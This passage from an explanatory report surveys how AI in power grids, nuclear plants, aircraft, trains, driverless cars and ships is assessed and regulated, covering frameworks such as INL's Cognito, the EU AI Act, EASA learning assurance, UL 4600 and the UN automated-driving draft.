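Idaho National Laboratory's Cognito framework is more developed but less ambitious. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps in which a utility identifies a problem, chooses an AI application, checks whether it is ready, plans the project and selects safeguards. A catalogue grades applications by consequence, from low to highest, and by whether the technology is ready now. The workbook treats AI as an assistant to human judgement and advises utilities to start small.

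The web version, Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, calculates a risk score from 1 to 45 using nine categories of consequence, including safety and continuity of service. Projects with higher scores should get stronger safeguards, but there is no mandatory checklist, so two utilities with the same score could choose very different safeguards.

A utility can complete Cognito's first phase in one meeting and use the result to decide whether to go ahead. This phase covers the plan and the utility's own organisation, not the model's performance. The score can help managers choose which projects to examine first, but unlike a safety integrity level, it doesn't correspond to a failure rate. Both tools are voluntary, and no regulator has to accept the results.

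### New York's inventory

New York requires utilities to tell the state's Public Service Commission where they use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports on the order the commission issued on 17 September. The order opened an inquiry, which the headline calls an audit, so it came with no findings about how well utilities check their AI.

New York's electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to list all their uses of AI and disclose their policies for managing it. The commission will compare these policies with widely accepted frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Utilities must then report twice a year, and the commission will use the answers to decide what further regulation is needed, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

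The known uses are mostly advisory. Utilities use AI to predict outages and demand, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images for vegetation that needs cutting. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in customer service and inspections. The commission is still concerned that false outputs, configuration errors and "functional brittleness" could affect the safety of the network.

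The commission's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. That could cover demand forecasting software from the 1990s as well as a new language model. A broad definition is sensible for a first inventory, because old neural networks can also lose accuracy as conditions change. But it may produce long lists in which the few systems that act by themselves are hard to find. Asking utilities to mark every system that can change a physical setting would fix this.

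Other states may follow. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and its consumer advocate asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review, citing statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). They want details of each system and its level of human oversight (WSHU, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). The utilities do not have to do anything unless the regulator acts on the petition.

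### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have more power over individual plants than NERC has over control-room software, because they license each plant and can refuse a design. They have approached AI cautiously. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications, but they state that it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024).

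The 27-page paper asks plants to manage AI based on the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. A tool that searches maintenance manuals is low on both, while a system that decides by itself when to shut down a reactor is high on both. Risk can't be judged by autonomy alone, because a tool that only recommends when to inspect a safety valve could still do serious harm if engineers always follow it. The paper also covers human factors, the design of systems that contain AI, and how to manage and document AI over its life.

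The US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators do not appear to have approved AI to perform a safety function, such as shutting down a reactor, or to have issued binding rules specific to AI. In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected to receive licence applications involving AI within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023). It has since commissioned research on gaps in its rules, and in September 2025 it published a new AI strategy. A year later, its seventh public workshop on AI covered progress on regulatory questions and the agency's own use of the technology. The British and Canadian regulators appear to be relying on their existing licensing systems, which require a plant's operator to justify changes that affect safety.

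The existing rules are strict enough to stop most careless uses. American plants have long been able to change equipment or software without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first, but only if an evaluation shows, among other things, that the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction and doesn't create a new type of accident. Software that suggests when to service an office ventilation fan would pass easily, but a neural network in the shutdown system wouldn't, because engineers couldn't calculate how often it would fail or list all the ways it might.

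A plant could still apply to the NRC for approval, but both would need a way to judge the evidence. Dennis, an NRC official, said in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that there were few agreed standards for AI. He called today's engineering principles "a perfect starting point" for anyone planning to use AI in a regulated function in the near term. That is reasonable advice for a monitoring tool, but the developer of a learned shutdown system would still have no test to pass.

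### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed binding law on AI in electricity supply. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a *safety component* in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

The Act's explanatory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that it doesn't need in order to function. A pressure monitor in a water network is an example. This description fits protection systems better than main controllers, as the table shows.

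| Use of AI | Likely to be high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting prices for electricity traders | No | It has no safety function |
| Detecting cyberattacks on a control centre | No | The explanatory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity |
| Disconnecting a line before it overheats | Yes | It directly protects people and equipment |
| Running shunt reactors as the main voltage control | Unclear | A failure could endanger people, but the grid needs voltage control to function |

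The law's main definition probably covers both a learned controller and the backup device that protects against it. Covering only the backup would be odd, and the definition carries more legal weight than the explanatory text, but a court may have to decide. A listed system can also be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task that doesn't materially affect a decision. The developer decides whether the exemption applies and has to document that assessment.

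Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and build in automatic logging. They must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they chose beforehand. The design must let people understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and stop it.

The Act doesn't set the thresholds. Developers of AI for this kind of infrastructure also assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to check it before sale. A developer could therefore choose an easy test, pass it and declare the system compliant, although a national authority could challenge the result later. IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessment than this at SIL 4.

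Once a system is in use, its developer must collect data on its performance. The utility must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use of the system if it becomes dangerous. Developers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. The deadline is two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

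The word "irreversible" doesn't fit grids well, because almost every blackout ends. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, operators restored power within a day. If AI caused a similar blackout, harm to people's health or serious damage to property could still make it reportable, but the developer might argue that the two-day reporting limit didn't apply. The reporting duty doesn't cover a dangerous command that a protection system blocked in time.

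These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption could cover a controller that a utility installs in 2027 and retrains every month, because it isn't clear when retraining counts as a significant design change.

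### Montana's law

Montana passed a much shorter law in 2025, the Right to Compute Act, mainly to limit government restrictions on owning and using computers. The law also covers "critical" AI systems that control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The company that deploys such a system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

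The duty is binding but requires little. The company writes the policy after it deploys the system, so the law doesn't require it to test the system first. The law also sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require the company to report incidents. Careful utilities would already have such a policy, and a utility could comply even if its control-room staff never read the policy.

### Are AI-specific rules needed?

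The table compares the main measures for grids.

| Measure | Binding? | Tests before use | Reports to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Yes | Security tests for changes to critical systems | Large disturbances and long losses of monitoring |
| New York order | Yes | None | AI uses, twice a year |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027 | Against thresholds the developer sets | Serious incidents |
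| Montana law | Yes | None | None |
| Nine-agency guidance | No | Recommended, without a pass mark | None |

The argument for relying on grid operators' existing duties is that customers need a reliable grid, whatever software runs it. A rule about results also avoids disputes over what counts as AI and doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. If a learned controller pushes the voltage outside its limits, the operator is responsible, as it would be for a faulty conventional program. Most AI on the grid still only gives advice, so detailed rules for AI might mainly add paperwork to demand forecasts that have worked for decades.

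But rules about results work best when failures are frequent enough to reveal a bad system before it causes a disaster. Large blackouts are too rare for that, and penalties afterwards don't undo the harm. NERC handles the same problem with people by requiring them to qualify before they may direct the grid. It is hard to justify having no comparable check for software that takes over some of their decisions.

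Waiting for failures to reveal missing rules can also take a long time. After solar inverters disconnected together during the 2016 Blue Cut fire, NERC at first responded mostly with alerts and advice. FERC ordered mandatory standards for inverter-based generation in 2023. In February 2026, it was still dealing with NERC's requests to approve some of them, including one on checking grid models against reality (FERC, 2026). Large groups of inverters kept disconnecting in the meantime.

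The nuclear regulator's position may be shifting in the same direction. According to an opinion piece in Fierce Network, the NRC used to regard its technology-neutral rules as generally sufficient, and its new research on verifying adaptive AI is an implicit admission that AI fails differently. The NRC is doing this research, but that is weaker evidence of a shift than the article suggests, because a regulator might study a technology and conclude that its existing rules work.

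AI-specific rules can also require little. Montana's law requires only a document, and the EU's rules let developers set their own thresholds. Regulators couldn't easily set better thresholds today, because nobody has enough evidence to say what error rate in a voltage controller would keep a grid as safe as it is now.

The case is stronger for a few narrow requirements that don't depend on such a number. Regulators could require utilities to notify them before AI controls equipment by itself, record which software version made each decision, show in a yearly exercise that they can run the grid without AI, and report cases where a person or a protection system stopped a dangerous command. The nine agencies already recommend logs and fallback plans, so careful utilities would have little extra to do. The main objection is security, since a list of every AI controller on the grid would help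 an attacker. Regulators would have to keep the list confidential, as they already do with other details of critical grid equipment.

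## How is AI in aircraft, trains and driverless vehicles checked today?

Transport regulators usually have more direct control over new technology than electricity regulators do. An airliner can't carry passengers until an authority has approved its design, and in Europe the same is true of trains and cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so US regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. No country has long experience of approving software trained on data that can kill people if it fails, and many of the rules for it are still drafts.

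### Aviation: how much the AI does and how much harm it could do

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI into levels by how much it leaves for people to do. The descriptions below come from a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and the examples are hypothetical.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts engine readings for an annual report |
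| 1 | Helps a person analyse information or decide | Suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changes the radio frequency while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flies a cargo drone |

These levels describe only how autonomous a system is. A level 1 display that shows pilots where the runway is could still contribute to a crash if it showed the wrong place. EASA therefore also uses the existing software levels, from A (most critical) to E. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA will at first refuse applications with learned components at level A or B. That limits machine learning to functions whose failure could at worst cause injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew. Developers can't claim a lower level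 just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

EASA treats AI tools used on the ground similarly. A tool may not need approval if a maintenance company's staff fully and independently check everything it produces, but it does if they rely on its output. The exemption is reasonable in principle, but a company should have to show that its inspectors reach their own conclusions before they see the tool's. Radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when they saw wrong suggestions presented as coming from AI.

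### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's method for checking a learned component is *learning assurance*, a planned set of activities to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model meets its requirements. Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with design down the left side and testing up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V underneath for data and training, and together they form a W.

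The developer of a hypothetical camera system that finds the runway and shows it to the pilot would first define the *operational domain* of the whole system and the narrower *operational design domain* of the model. For example, the aircraft might land by day and night, but the model might only work by day, on paved runways and at approach angles of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives developers no further guidance on writing these definitions. The paper proposes a standard table for them. The definitions need measurable limits, such as "visibility of at least 5 km", because a tester cannot check "good visibility".

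The developer next sets requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, then divides the data into separate sets for training, tuning and testing the model. Video raises the same problem as minute-by-minute grid readings, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes how NASA researchers put whole blocks of a video into either the training set or the test set and threw away the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

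Developers train the model on the ground, and it doesn't learn in flight. They record the data, settings and tools so that an investigator can trace how each version was made. EASA prefers developers to rely on checks of the finished model. Those who use the training process as evidence must also show that their training tools are reliable.

Verification then has to show that the model *generalises*, which means that it works on images it hasn't seen. EASA asks for a numerical bound, and learning theory offers one:

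$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *N* is the number of different models that training could have produced, *n* is the number of independent training images and *δ* is the chance that the bound is wrong. A small network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With a million images and *δ* at 5%, the square root is 0.33. The bound is then far too weak to be useful, because a model that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong a third of the time.

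A separate test set gives a much smaller margin. The developer tests only one finished model, so *N* is 1, and a million independent test images reduce the margin to about 1 in 800. If the model makes no mistakes on them, the rule of three gives a tighter bound of 3 in a million.

But these bounds hold only if the images come from the same conditions as real flights. Brat warns that assuming this for runway images would lead to overconfidence. His group instead built test sets increasingly unlike the training data and measured how quickly performance fell. This shows how far conditions can change before the model becomes unreliable, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

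The developer also has to check the model on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the one used for training. Engineers may round the model's numbers to make it fit, and they must show that the rounding doesn't make the model worse. If the hardware changes later, they must analyse which checks to repeat.

Finally, the system has to record enough data in service for the developer to monitor its safety and investigators to reconstruct an accident. It must also give pilots an explanation they can use while flying. For the runway display, that might be an outline drawn over the camera image, which a pilot can compare with the view from the window.

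Learning assurance partly solves the problem of tracing requirements, because an auditor can follow a model back to its data even if nobody can interpret its individual parameters. So far, too few learned systems have flown to measure how much each learning assurance step reduces accidents.

### European rules and the industry standard

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, adapting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, but not level 3 systems (advanced automation). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

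A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled two consultations on this work, one in the first quarter of 2026 for the parts of aviation named in the EU AI Act and one in the last quarter for others, such as airports. The plan also included a formal opinion on the first group that year, but in September AVweb still described the second proposal as a future step. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations or sets of rules to amend, on subjects from pilot licences to drones and airports.

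EASA (2026) has released a draft of its next guidance paper, the first to cover level 3 and reinforcement learning. It addresses future flights where the responsible person is somewhere else or isn't present at all. Like the earlier papers, it is guidance rather than law.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a more detailed aerospace standard since 2019, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to software level C. It will leave out cybersecurity and human factors, and defer reinforcement learning to a second edition.

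The draft treats a model in service like any other software, which either meets its requirements or doesn't. This makes the assessor's job clearer, but a model can meet its requirements and still make mistakes. If the runway display has to be right in 99.9% of images, an error on one image isn't a defect in the model, and engineers must design the rest of the system to cope with it.

The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. That month EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a new target of 31 December 2026. The six-month delay isn't surprising given the number of comments, but EASA and aircraft makers need the standard so that they can agree on what counts as sufficient evidence.

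### What regulators have approved so far

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, it calls for using existing safety methods wherever they work and beginning with less critical functions. It separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also warns against treating AI like a person, because the people who design it must remain responsible.

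The best-documented project is a cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends an efficient altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional program that needed much more computing power. The function is rated level D, one level above functions whose failure would have no effect on safety. Collins gave the FAA details of the network, its training data, the conditions it was meant for and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such a network could comply with the rules, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper.

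The FAA agreed on a method of showing compliance, which is a narrower achievement than certifying an AI pilot. Collins had also chosen an easy case, because the conventional program can calculate the right answer for as many test flights as engineers want, whereas people have to label runway images. The paper describing the project has three authors, one of whom works for Collins, so it isn't an independent assessment.

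In Europe, EASA already applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but none appear in EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work. There is no well-documented case of a regulator approving a neural network to fly a passenger aircraft. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X comes closest in some ways because a computer worked out its advice, but that advice is stored in a fixed table, and pilots or conventional autopilots carry it out.

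### Driverless metros without machine learning

Driverless trains have carried passengers since the 1980s, in cities such as Kobe, Lille and Vancouver. Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4. At grade 2, the train starts, runs and stops by itself, but a driver stays in the cab. At grade 4, no staff need to be on board.

Engineers keep two parts of a train's control system separate. Automatic train operation chooses the speed and stops the train at the platform, while automatic train protection overrides it if necessary, as a monitor does in runtime assurance. Usually only the protection part needs the highest safety integrity level.

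Neither part needs image recognition. Many railways detect trains with a *track circuit*, which sends a small current through the rails. A train's wheels and axles connect one rail to the other, so the current no longer reaches the detector and the system treats that stretch as occupied. A broken wire also stops the current, so this fault halts traffic instead of hiding a train. Newer metros mostly use radio to report each train's position.

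A track circuit can't detect a person or a fallen tree, so metros keep people and objects away from the track with tunnels, viaducts, fences and often platform-edge doors. The metros' safety record is good evidence for conventional automation on a closed line, but it shows very little about AI.

### Looking for obstacles on an open line

Ordinary railways have level crossings, trees and thousands of kilometres of track that people can walk onto. Drivers are expected to watch for these hazards, but engineers have never had to specify what a driver should see.

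Long stopping distances make trains difficult to automate. The train in the earlier example, travelling at 144 km/h, needs 1,223 metres to stop. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is only about 5 pixels high in the image from a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over a 60-degree view. A 10-degree lens raises this to about 32 pixels, but on a curve the track soon leaves its view.

False alarms are the opposite problem. If a model checked ten images a second and wrongly detected an obstacle in one of every 100,000, a train that braked each time would make an unnecessary emergency stop about every three hours. Braking only after the model detects an obstacle in several images reduces false alarms but leaves less distance to stop.

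Human train drivers can't always stop in time either. If a driver notices an obstacle 500 metres away and the brakes take two seconds to act, the train still hits it at about 115 km/h. European rules allow a railway to justify a change by comparing it with a system that people already accept, and a human driver is the obvious comparison. That could be a fairly low standard at high speed, but the railway would still need measurements of how reliably drivers notice obstacles in fog, at night and after hours of empty track.

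The German project safe.trAIn worked on how to argue that such a system is safe. Siemens and 16 partners began the publicly funded project in 2022, using a driverless regional train as their example. Researchers defined the conditions in which the train would run, then listed reasons a learned model could be unsafe, such as poor labels or sensitivity to small changes in an image. They turned each concern into a checkable requirement and connected the results in a safety case. A hypothetical requirement for label quality is that a second team finds errors in the labels of no more than 1 in 1,000 people.

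The project also developed a process for repeating these checks whenever engineers change the data or model. It mainly produced methods, guidelines and a worked example, rather than an approved driverless train. An assessor can use the method to find a gap in an argument, but not to decide how many missed obstacles are acceptable. Even a long list of concerns may leave out the one that causes an accident.

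In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska estimated the risk of a system for slow driverless freight trains that combines three detection modules, each with two channels. They found that the risk could be acceptable under certain assumptions. One of the most important is that the modules fail independently, but thick fog could easily make them fail together.

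Driverless trains are much easier to run on remote lines than on a regional line through German villages. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, with approval from the national rail safety regulator. The trains run over open country, but few people live nearby and the company monitors its level crossings.

### Cars: approval or self-certification

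In Europe, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Independent engineers test sample vehicles and check documents, and approval in one EU country is generally valid in the others. EU rules from 2022 extended this system to fully automated vehicles, at first only for up to 1,500 cars of each type a year. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and evidence, carries out tests and receives reports on vehicles in use.

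American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the national regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve them before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and ordinary safety equipment can therefore meet every standard even if it drives badly. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

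Some states fill part of this gap. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Its Department of Motor Vehicles used this power to suspend Cruise. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but the state relies largely on the companies' own statements that their vehicles meet the conditions.

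The difference matters most for software updates. Waymo did not have to ask NHTSA before installing the August 2025 release that made its cars pass stopped school buses. In countries that apply United Nations rules on software updates, a manufacturer has to assess whether each update affects the vehicle's approval, and return to the approval authority if it does. An authority might still have missed the Waymo fault, because an assessor would have had to think of rerunning the school-bus tests.

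### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the original drafting. The standard lists many topics, from sensor faults to cleaning and maintenance, and a developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then examines the safety case.

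It also asks developers to choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case was false. For example, if the case assumes that the car's map almost always identifies the outermost lane correctly, engineers would count map errors in service, even those that cause no accidents. Cruise's robotaxi had such an error when it dragged a woman along the street, and counting similar errors might have exposed the weakness earlier.

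UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't prescribe particular tests. This lets it cover very different vehicles, but two companies could both follow it while accepting very different levels of risk. No federal rule requires American companies to use it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Engineers derive requirements for the AI from those for the whole vehicle, manage the data through collection, labelling and testing, and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also plan how to monitor the AI after release. The standard works alongside ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers inadequate designs. The steps resemble EASA's learning assurance, but no regulator has to accept the result, and there is no limit on how critical the AI's task may be.

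### The United Nations regulation and Britain's Act

A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which scheduled a vote for June. If adopted then, the regulation would normally take effect in early 2027 in the countries that apply it.

The draft requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, present a safety case, pass tests on tracks and roads, and report how its vehicles perform in use. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Countries such as the United States could turn a parallel text into national law without giving up self-certification.

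Earlier UN rules covered a much narrower function, in which the car keeps its lane on a motorway and the driver has to take over when asked. Testers could list the main dangers, such as another car cutting in, fairly completely. A robotaxi in a city faces too many situations for a fixed list of tests, so the new regulation depends more on the quality of the safety case and of the people who assess it.

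Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for most driving offences committed while the vehicle is driving itself. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

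The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold important safety information from the government or give false information, and senior managers can be personally liable. Regulators can demand data, impose fines and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. These powers address the problem exposed by the Cruise investigation, which found that nobody had described the dragging to safety regulators.

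The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. By law, its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but an assessor would struggle, as Waymo did, to find a crash rate for careful drivers.

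### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. It planned to adopt a voluntary version for cargo ships in May 2026, learn from its use, and bring a mandatory version into force in January 2032. The code sets goals for functions such as navigation and keeping watch, and the country where a ship is registered decides whether the evidence shows that the ship meets them. A human master remains responsible but might not be on board. Ships usually have more time to react than cars, but a ship in a crowded strait can't simply stop, and a ship without a crew has nobody on board to fight a fire.

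### Should roads copy aviation?

Supporters of stricter road rules can point out that pedestrians never agreed to take part in a test. They can also point to aviation, which is extremely safe, probably in part because an authority checks designs before use. A faulty update can affect thousands of robotaxis at once, much as a design fault affects every aircraft of the same type.

The main argument against waiting for more proof of safety is that delay also leads to deaths. Airliners were already very safe when machine learning arrived, so few people die because of a delay there. But about 39,000 people a year die on American roads. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves at RAND modelled when to allow driverless cars. In most of their scenarios, allowing them once they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

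That result assumes the cars are already known to be 10% safer, which approval is supposed to establish. Suppose a new system would drive 1% of American miles. If it halves the death rate, a year's delay means about 195 deaths that it would have prevented. If it is five times as dangerous as human drivers, a year of use causes about 1,560 additional deaths. With a 90% chance that it is the safer kind and a 10% chance that it is the dangerous kind, a year of use would on average prevent 176 deaths and cause 156. But if regulators could recognise the dangerous kind and stop it within a month, the average number of deaths caused would fall from 156 to 13.

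Good monitoring can therefore partly replace a long delay, if a regulator can detect the problem quickly and has the power to act. It helps less with a rare fault that kills many people at once. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm in both cases.

Applying aviation's limits on learned software to roads would also effectively ban driverless cars like Waymo's, not just delay them. These cars rely on a learned model to detect people, and missing one can be fatal. EASA's initial limit and the first edition of the aviation standard exclude learned software from tasks this critical. Yet there is strong evidence that these cars have fewer ordinary injury crashes than human drivers.

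The more useful practices to copy are independent assessment before driverless use, a fresh review of important updates and reporting of near misses. None of these requires a company to prove that its system fails no more than once in a billion hours. Assessment also has limits. For example, the FAA approved the original 737 MAX after relying heavily on Boeing's own analysis. Unless an authority has enough expertise to challenge the manufacturer, approval may delay a system by months without making it much safer.

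### Who can stop a system

A regulator's right to withdraw permission is useful only if stopping the service is practical. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit in a day, and people could still travel by other means. Grounding an aircraft type or closing a railway line causes much wider disruption, so regulators have a strong reason to find problems before a system is in general use.

| Sector | Who approves | On what evidence | Who monitors | Who can withdraw permission |
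|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | EASA, the FAA or another national authority | Safety assessment, development records and tests | Manufacturers, airlines and the authority | The aviation authority |
| Trains in Europe | The EU rail agency or a national authority | Compliance with standards, tests and an independently assessed risk analysis | Operators, under national supervision | The authority that approved the train |
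| Automated cars in the EU | A national approval authority | Safety management, safety documents and tests | The manufacturer, which reports to authorities | The approval authority |
| Driverless cars in the US | No federal approval; some states issue permits | The company's own certification, plus state conditions | Companies, NHTSA and some states | States can suspend permits; NHTSA can order recalls |
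| Automated cars in Britain, under the full system | The government | Evidence of safe and legal driving | Responsible companies and government inspectors | The government |
| Autonomous ships | The country of registration | Evidence that the ship meets the code's goals | The operator, inspectors and port authorities | The country of registration; ports can detain a ship |
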